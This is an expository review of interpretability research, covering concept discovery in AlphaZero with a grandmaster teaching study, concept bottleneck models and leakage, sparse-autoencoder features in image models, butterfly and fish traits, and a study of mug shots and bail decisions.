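Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts that no player had named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, divide knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have and what only machines have. They argue that most interpretability research concerns the shared part. Their example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. A machine-only concept is new to everybody, whereas the unknown concepts discussed so far could be familiar ones, such as surprise.

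The method looks for a reason why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. During its search, AlphaZero follows a best line of play and also explores lines that it ends up rating lower. Schut and colleagues run the positions in both lines through the network and collect the activations. They then look for a vector v, one weight per activation, that gives the best line a higher score than the rejected line at every depth t:

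minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, favours vectors that use few activations. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

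To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are only three activations instead of 16,384, and they stand for material, king safety and piece activity. The constraints as printed also allow a vector of zeros, so this example requires the chosen line to lead by at least 1.

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference | Lead with v = (0, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −1, 2) | 1.0 |
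| 2 | (1, 3, 5) | (3, 2, 1) | (−2, 1, 4) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (4, 2, 4) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | 1.5 |

Material alone cannot explain the choice, because the chosen line is behind on material at depth 2. King safety alone fails at depth 1. Activity alone works at every depth with a weight of 0.5. The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also meets all three constraints, but its weights add up to 1.0 instead of 0.5. The total cannot be less than 0.5, because no difference at depth 1 is larger than 2. The answer is therefore (0, 0, 0.5), and the concept is "more active pieces".

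Nobody knows what the individual numbers in the real network mean, so the solution has no name. Many solutions would also fit a single pair of lines by accident, so Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off later, after one move, two moves and so on, and each branch adds its own constraints. They skip pairs in which the search rates both lines about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. If a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality, so that the concept is weaker in the chosen line.

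To steer the search towards advanced ideas, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move. A 75-point lead in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, means an expected score of about 61 per cent. For the same reason, they ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's through the same network and compared its layers by rank, which is the number of independent directions in a set of activations.

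| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games spread over about 5 per cent more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3 per cent more in layer 23, although their raw positions varied slightly less. The team searched those two layers. The gap is a reasonable guide to where to look but weak evidence of new knowledge, because a direction can add to the count without representing a chess idea.

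### Can a student learn it, and is it new?

Solving one such problem per position yields many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas while others capture quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues discard the vectors that cannot be taught. They test teachability using "prototypes", which are other positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one.

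1. They find prototypes for the concept and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student they take an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. They train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set.
4. They count how often the two agree on the best move in the test set.

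This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20 per cent rule in step 2, so many vectors may have failed because no version of AlphaZero was weak enough on the concept but otherwise competent, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

For the concepts shown in the paper, students trained for 50 passes over a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions, so they evidently learned something about good chess in general as well as the particular concept.

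The novelty filter tests whether a concept is easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. For each set of games, the researchers extract the main directions in the activations, then try to reconstruct the concept vector from the first k of them. The concept vector in the example is (0, 0, 0.5). If the two main directions in human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no combination of them gets closer than 0.5. If the two in AlphaZero's games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction is exact. The novelty score is the human error minus AlphaZero's error, here 0.5, and a concept passes only if the score is positive for every k the researchers tried.

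The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is the easier of the two to pass, and probably too easy, because the researchers derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, which gives those games' directions an advantage. It also compares each concept with what grandmasters have played, which is not quite the same as what they know. A player may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure.

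### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In phase 1 the players solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines. In phase 3 they solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The article gives 36 to 48 puzzles per player, including the phase 2 repeats, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

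| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. The later article gives 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 points, which matches the older figure. All four players improved under either figure, and together they went from 25 to 47 per cent.

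For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This leads to the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

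That free move is the point of the plan. A few moves later White lets Black take the queen and gets a knight and a bishop in return, giving up 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. White then goes on developing, where players would normally attack immediately after such a sacrifice. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would have a lost position if that pawn were still on h7.

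The other published puzzle for this concept is quite different. White plays a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later, in one line, White gives up the b-pawn directly in front of its king. Most players would leave that pawn alone. The grandmaster thought the queen move was useful but called the pawn push "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles use small tactical threats to improve the position of the pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice. They concede that the exact link between the puzzles is not obvious, and that any description in words will sound like ideas people already have. They also drew a graph connecting the vector to named concepts, in which the vector was positively linked to White's space, meaning control of territory on the board. The graph relates the concept to familiar ones but does not define it. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was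 from examples alone.

Of the 13 concepts in the study, eight produced a higher score in phase 3, three the same score and two a lower one. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and uneven puzzle difficulty as possible reasons why some scores did not improve. Some of the plans may also be too difficult for people. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 to break through. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

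### How much the scores show

With only four puzzles before and four after, a score for one concept can easily change by luck. A player who learned nothing and always had a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle would do better the second time about a third of the time, worse about a third, and equally well about a third. Across 13 concepts, that would give four or five rises and as many falls. The actual result was better, with eight rises and two falls. But the same player would go from none solved to at least two about once in 12 tries, so about one of the 13 concepts would be expected to show that improvement by chance. The improvement on the bishop-and-queen concept is therefore not evidence by itself that anybody learned it.

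Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. The results include eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which gives a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but the evidence would be much weaker, with the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of about seven.

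If the improvement is real, its cause is unclear because the study had no control group. The puzzles in phase 3 were new, and although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, a dozen per player is too few to guarantee equal difficulty. The players may also have picked up a general habit of looking for strange, quiet moves after seeing AlphaZero play a dozen of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that world champions look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but their student networks improved on random positions after training on prototypes, and people might do the same. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before attempting the same final puzzles would help show what caused the improvement.

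Another difficulty is that "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually good, but another may be just as good. McGrath and colleagues had found a clear example in the Ruy Lopez opening, where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally sound. They trained AlphaZero four times. Before any search, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of 93 and 89 per cent, and the other two gave the alternative 89 and 86 per cent. A player taught by one of these networks could score higher by learning which reply it usually favours. It is also unclear whether a concept found in one training run would appear in another.

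Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The filters and the student networks provide fair evidence that the vectors carry information useful for playing well. Whether people learned particular new concepts from them is much less certain.

### Later work on chess programs

In 2024, Yoann Poupart proposed contrastive sparse autoencoders, which also compare pairs of continuations but learn a dictionary of features at once instead of solving a separate problem for each concept. McGrath and colleagues had seen signs of look-ahead in the captured queens, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* points to further evidence of it inside chess networks.

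In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for known concepts in a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Methods for detecting concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 per cent accurate in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in the deeper ones. The drop in accuracy could mean that the deep layers hold concepts foreign to people, or that the network discards information about the centre once it has used it to choose a move. Several human concepts also became harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers.

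To see whether a network has learned a concept or memorised typical positions, the researchers also built a test from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces and so makes opening theory useless. Experts marked six concepts in 240 such positions. The network's rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960. A probe that works on ordinary positions could therefore be detecting patterns that accompany a concept only in familiar openings.

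In the newest approach, Press and Golubev (2026) use a language model to write concepts as short computer programs, without using the network's activations. Each program, or motif, takes a position and returns true or false, so anyone who can read code can see what it means. Their method, BinProp, described in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tests each proposed motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For instance, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap exceeds one point and the motif does not largely repeat a stronger one. After each failure, the language model gets feedback and tries again, for 100 rounds in all.

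To explain a particular move, BinProp picks motifs that have a large gap and are mostly true after the good move and mostly false after a weaker one. Press and Golubev then test these motifs on 24 new positions. Eight follow the good move and keep the advantage, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are "nearby negatives", which begin with the good move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The score is the lowest of the accuracies on the three groups. The nearby negatives expose explanations that rely on accidental differences. For example, when asked directly for an explanation, Anthropic's Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This fitted the examples it had seen but was also true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

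Across eight language models, the average score rose from 0.079 with direct questions to 0.235 with BinProp. The best score was 0.296, for Fable 5. Tossing a coin for every position would score higher, about 0.35 on average, because each of the three accuracies would usually be near a half. Real motifs often give the same answer for all the closely related positions in a test, which makes one of the accuracies zero. The score is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging whether an explanation is good.

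Two other tests support the ranking to some extent. Press and Golubev built linear models that evaluate positions using only a set of ten motifs, and models using higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation more often. They also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations with and without BinProp. The players preferred those with BinProp in 60 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so they may have had no preference.

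BinProp also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without any adjustment, which helps because few ready-made functions exist outside chess. Its motifs have clear meanings, unlike AlphaZero's vectors, but many of the most common ones, such as a lead in material or a pair of bishops, are already in textbooks. A few are odd, including one that counts only the pieces in the middle of the board and another that compares the shares of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece moved. Press and Golubev measured how unusual a motif was by comparing it with those of other language models, not with human games or books, so nobody yet knows whether a grandmaster would find any of them new.

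## Image classifiers without hand-labelled attributes

Programmers had written functions to label chess positions, but nobody has written one to detect a visual feature such as "hooked beak". Researchers who wanted an image classifier with interpretable features at first had to pay people to label the images. Newer methods take the concepts from a language model or from the image model's own embeddings. These methods avoid most of the labelling, but researchers then lack the labels they would need to check whether the concepts are named correctly.

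### Birds and knees labelled by hand

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an idea from about 2009, in which a model predicts named concepts and then uses only those to make its final prediction. They tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

The bird collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not birdwatchers, labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, giving about 3.7 million labels. Only one person supplied each label, and people disagreed about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every bird the most common answer for its species on each attribute, and kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

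The knee collection has 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded how severe the osteoarthritis was and recorded signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh and colleagues used ten of these signs as concepts. They dropped eight others, including cysts, because at least 95 per cent of the X-rays did not show them, leaving too few examples for the model to learn from.

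"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training the two halves of the model. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first half's concept predictions. Joint training trains both halves together to minimise the task error plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ favours the task.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
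|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not lower accuracy on the knee X-rays, but with joint training it lowered accuracy on the bird images by 2.4 percentage points. A sequential model trained on a quarter of the knee X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

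A person can also correct a concept. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that value, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts cut the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy rose substantially only after they corrected several groups of attributes (all the wing colours, for example, form one group). The simulation involved no radiologists and assumed an expert who never made a mistake. The bird corrections also partly revealed the answer, because the "true" attributes described the species rather than the individual photograph.

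When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the knee task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The second half of the model had evidently learned to use information in the concept scores other than the named concepts.

### Missing concepts and leakage

Labelling concepts is expensive, every new task needs its own list, and the finished list may still be incomplete. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an artificial task to see what happens when a concept is missing. The answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts held, but the model had labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the third decides the answer, so a model given only the two has to guess. A classifier given their true values reached an AUC of 0.875, the most that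 this information allows, whereas the jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999.

It could do this only because the scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the third. This is called leakage, which means that a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named for. Scores can leak because they are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can hold much more information than a yes or no.

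Training the concept model and the classifier separately does not stop concept scores from carrying unintended information about the image. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection without any fours or fives. The right answer was always no, so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second model trained on the scores did so with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. This distance varies by digit, so it helps to identify them.

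*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a measurable definition:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, ĉ the scores, c their yes-or-no versions, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, c is always "no, no", which leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even. Predictions that are right 69 per cent of the time leave at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

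Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee models too. They trained models that each used a single concept, and compared their errors with those of predictions made from the radiologist's value for that concept. The radiologist's values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, far lower than a single concept should allow. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those from the radiologist's values. Predictions from all ten of the radiologist's values had an error of only 0.16, so the list of knee concepts was nearly complete, and most of the full model's mistakes came from misreading the X-rays.

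One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that this rules out leakage by definition when the concepts are also learned separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the digits. They also suggest using leakage to check whether the list of concepts is complete. If the scores predict the answer much better than their yes-or-no versions do, the list is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing.

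Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels affected each bird concept. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the legs. They caution that the tracing methods may not suit such models. The species-level labels may be partly responsible, because if every crow is labelled as having black legs, a model can predict leg colour from any part of a crow. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a better result. The concept "a blue-gray body" pointed to the right place in 96.7 per cent of photographs of indigo buntings, compared with 1.7 per cent for "a red face", which the species lacks. However, a body is a much larger target than a leg, and these figures are for a single species.

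### Asking a language model for the concepts

By 2023, researchers had replaced the annotators with two pretrained models, a language model to propose the concepts and an image-text model to score them. The best-known image-text model, OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that each picture's embedding is close to its caption's. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how an influential example of this approach, the Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model, works.

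1. GPT-3 receives the name of each class and lists concepts that might help to recognise it. For "zebra", these could include "black and white stripes".
2. The image-text model embeds every phrase and every training image. An image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. A linear layer learns to predict these scores from the embedding that an image network produces.
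4. A second linear layer predicts the class from the scores, with most of its weights at zero so that each decision depends on few concepts.

Nobody has to label images by attribute, but an expert can still supply the list of attributes. A haematologist, for example, could list the features that distinguish blood cells. If a language model generates the list, it may include concepts that are not visible in a picture or that the image model cannot detect.

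### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoided that problem by starting from what CLIP already represents.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with an L1 penalty, on CLIP's embeddings of about three million web images.
2. They ran the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP's text encoder. Each direction in the SAE's dictionary took the word with the most similar embedding as its name.
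3. For each new task, they fitted a linear classifier to the strengths of the SAE features, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

The second step doesn't need a language model to read examples, because the dictionary directions lie in the same space as CLIP's word embeddings. The dictionary and its names stay the same from task to task. Rao and colleagues compared the resulting classifier with an unconstrained linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings and with two methods that get their concepts from a language model, LaBo and the Label-Free model. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly when all of them used the same version of CLIP.

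| Method | ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | not reported | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Label-Free | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |

With a different CLIP network, LaBo scored slightly higher on both CIFAR datasets. Discover-then-Name trailed by at most about one percentage point in this table, even though nobody had chosen its concepts for the task.

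The names are less reliable than the accuracy, because every direction gets the nearest word in the vocabulary even when no word is close. Two directions were named "bridges", though one was active on arch bridges and the other on suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each direction got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". A direction named "toaster" helped classify a junkyard, apparently because of the corroded metal.

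People who looked at the images that most strongly activated each feature judged SAE features to be more consistent and more accurately named than single CLIP units. Features whose direction was far from any word did poorly. Rao and colleagues also compared the named features with people's labels on a collection of scenes. Labels given by both sources made up 18.3 per cent of those given by either. Using CLIP directly to match images to each label produced a higher overlap, 22.0 per cent. There may therefore be little reason to discover concepts that are already known.

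### Random words classify almost as well

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a linear bottleneck model with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and then with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Both versions still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Nonsense strings can work in place of meaningful concepts because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the first layer multiplies the embedding x by a table of weights A and the second multiplies the result by B, the output is BAx, which a single linear layer with weights BA would also produce. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier needs only x₁. If two nonsense strings have the scores s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂, the second layer can recover x₁ exactly as (s₁ + s₂)/2, whatever the strings mean. A very short list of concepts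 would lose some of the embedding, but the lists in use are often long. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings.

*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study that supports the same conclusion. A classifier trained on true concept labels agreed with the true concepts about 97 per cent of the time, compared with close to zero for one trained on CLIP's scores.

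Discover-then-Name has a ReLU between its two linear steps, so this algebra does not apply to it directly. But its classifier never uses the names, so replacing them with random strings would not change the accuracies in the table. These accuracies are close to those of the unconstrained classifier because the SAE reconstructs the embedding well. If x is nearly Dz + a, any weighted sum of the numbers in x is nearly a weighted sum of the strengths in z, plus a constant. Accuracy therefore shows that the features preserve information, but it is no evidence that their names are right.

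Rao and colleagues tested the names by using them to decide which concepts a model should keep when classifying photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, the background always matched the type of bird. In the test photographs, the backgrounds were mixed, and the model classified only 57.5 per cent of water birds on land correctly. When the researchers kept only the concepts related to birds, that figure rose to 71.3 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8 per cent. In this case, the names were accurate enough to guide a useful correction.

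Tapli and colleagues also propose changing the model by putting a ReLU inside the concept predictor, so that the layers no longer collapse into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy on the 100 classes by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60 per cent. The drop shows that the concepts now matter, but guessing would give only 1 per cent, so the meaningless scores still carry a great deal of information.

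They also suggest checking a list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 scores are equal. On the ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, concepts about Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on birds, where hand-labelled attributes averaged 4.31 and concepts about Roman law 4.49. Either the image-text model barely recognises such fine details, or entropy is a poor measure of whether it does.

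The added ReLU lowers accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues also trained the model to imitate an unconstrained classifier. That raised its accuracy on the 100 classes from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent, while the unconstrained classifier reached 91.3 per cent. With the best image network they tried, the imitating model reached 96.1 per cent and the unconstrained one 96.6. They concede that models trained by imitation still need testing for leakage.

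### Comparing sparse autoencoders with human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested whether SAE features correspond to attributes that people have labelled. They used the bird photographs, with all 312 attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 directions, on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model that learns without captions. They did not use the annotations to train the SAEs.

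Klotz and colleagues first looked for the feature that best matched each attribute by F1 score. An SAE may split one concept over several features, so they also built groups of up to three. Suppose images 1 to 6 show a striped belly. One feature is active on images 1 to 3 and another on images 4 to 7, which gives them F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.60. A group that is active whenever either feature is active scores 0.92. They built each group by picking a precise feature, setting aside the images it covered, and looking for another feature that covered the rest, until F1 no longer improved.

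A feature can match "umbrella" only because it is active on rainy streets. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and in 2,534 pairs of scenes, one kind of object disappears. People checked all the scene pairs but only the bird pairs that an automatic test had flagged. Roughly one in ten of the unflagged bird pairs may be faulty.

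The score for these pairs is Δadd − Δrem. Δadd is the average change in the group matched to the new attribute, counting +1 when it switches on and −1 when it switches off. Δrem is the same average for the group matched to the attribute that disappears. If the first group switches on in 40 per cent of pairs and off in 5 per cent, Δadd is 0.35. If the second switches off in 30 per cent and on in 5 per cent, Δrem is −0.25, and the score is 0.60 out of a possible 2. Scenes only lose objects, so their maximum score is 1.

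Both tests gave much lower scores to an untrained SAE and to random activations than to trained SAEs. Three measures from earlier work failed this basic check. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on either collection, another failed the check on the birds, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

Groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did. With one type of SAE on the scenes, the groups' average F1 score was higher than that of an untrained SAE by 0.34 with 256 directions and by 0.40 with 2,048. Matches were weaker on birds, where every SAE fell well short of probes trained on the labels. The embeddings therefore contained much more information about the attributes than the SAE features isolated. The matched features were also not fully selective. Klotz and colleagues call the drift low, but when one bird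 attribute changed, the groups for unchanged attributes still switched on or off 21 per cent of the time. For scenes the figure was 12 per cent.

Larger dictionaries were often worse. On CLIP embeddings of birds, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 directions, but their scores on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice may not hold for every image model, because with DINOv2, one type of SAE did best on the edited bird pairs with its largest dictionaries.

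In one failure, a feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. In another, no feature captured purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. In a third, the group for orange upperparts was most active on birds with orange anywhere, including some with orange only on their underparts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain mathematically why features and concepts need not match one to one. In an SAE with a ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in embedding space. It can isolate a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. Several features together can isolate concepts that a single feature cannot, if a concept counts as present only when all of them are active.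 Klotz and colleagues instead count a concept as present when any feature in its group is active, so their groups cannot combine "orange" with "upperparts" to get "orange upperparts". Some of their poor matches may therefore come from how they combined features.

The annotations are another limit because, as with the FIXScore, a feature that tracks a real quality gets no credit if nobody labelled that quality.

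### Traits of fish and butterflies

Biologists who compare species want features that nobody has labelled. Experts take a long time to measure and describe animals by hand. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses SAEs to build a dataset of traits from photographs of specimens in the BIOSCAN collection. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features correspond to traits that biologists already know.

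They used DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, and divided each image into 256 patches. Each patch has its own activations, so a feature can be located within the image. For each kind of object in everyday scenes, they measured how well the best feature ranked patches showing the object above patches without it. On this measure (average precision, where 1 is perfect), an ordinary SAE averaged 0.224 and an improved SAE 0.389. The best of three older methods reached 0.093. One of the three was related to the factorisation that researchers had tried on AlphaZero.

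Beattie and colleagues trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. Average precision was 0.543. Seven of the ten parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin, had a feature that scored at least 0.3. Parts that took up few patches were harder to find, which is a drawback for discovery because an unrecorded trait may well be small or rare.

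The butterfly test was closer to a real research question. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and each has subspecies that match a subspecies of the other. Biologists have spent decades finding small differences between them. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 photographs and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species in three such pairs:

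selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here p is the AUC for telling one species from the other using only the strength of the feature. If p is 0.9 or 0.1, selectivity is 0.8. The calculation requires a species label for each photograph but no trait labels.

In all three pairs, the highest-ranked feature matched a known difference in the hindwing fringe, the shape of the hindwing rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. One photograph near the top of the ranking for *melpomene* was a mislabelled *erato*. A co-author who specialises in these wing patterns recognised three to five of the top five features for each pair as known traits.

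Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and leave new discoveries to future work. Any new trait would probably be among the features that the specialist did not recognise, of which there were up to two in each top five. But those features could also reflect lighting, wing damage or how a museum mounted its specimens. To tell the difference, biologists would have to describe each feature and look for it in butterflies from other collections.

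## What predicts an outcome in faces and in text

Beattie and colleagues could rank butterfly features without a list of traits because they knew the species in each photograph. Social scientists often have similar labels, such as which defendants a judge jailed or which headlines people clicked, and they want to describe in words what set those cases apart. A statistical model can often predict such outcomes from pixels or text, but its weights do not provide that description.

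### Faces and jailing decisions

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studies hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decide whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. They trained it on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 others, in which judges jailed 23 per cent of defendants.

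Using only the photograph, the network reached an AUC of 0.625, where chance is 0.5. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised this to 0.780. The photograph alone therefore gives 45 per cent of the full model's improvement over chance (0.125 of 0.280), or 27 per cent when measured by the share of variation explained. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. These results concern how judges behave and do not imply that a face reveals whether someone will commit a crime.

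Ludwig and Mullainathan tested how much of the network's predictions familiar features could explain. They collected data on sex, age, race and skin tone, and had people rate each face for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants the judge had jailed, to capture anything people notice but cannot put into words. The guesses were right 51.4 per cent of the time. All these measures together explained 22 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions, so the network had also detected something they did not capture.

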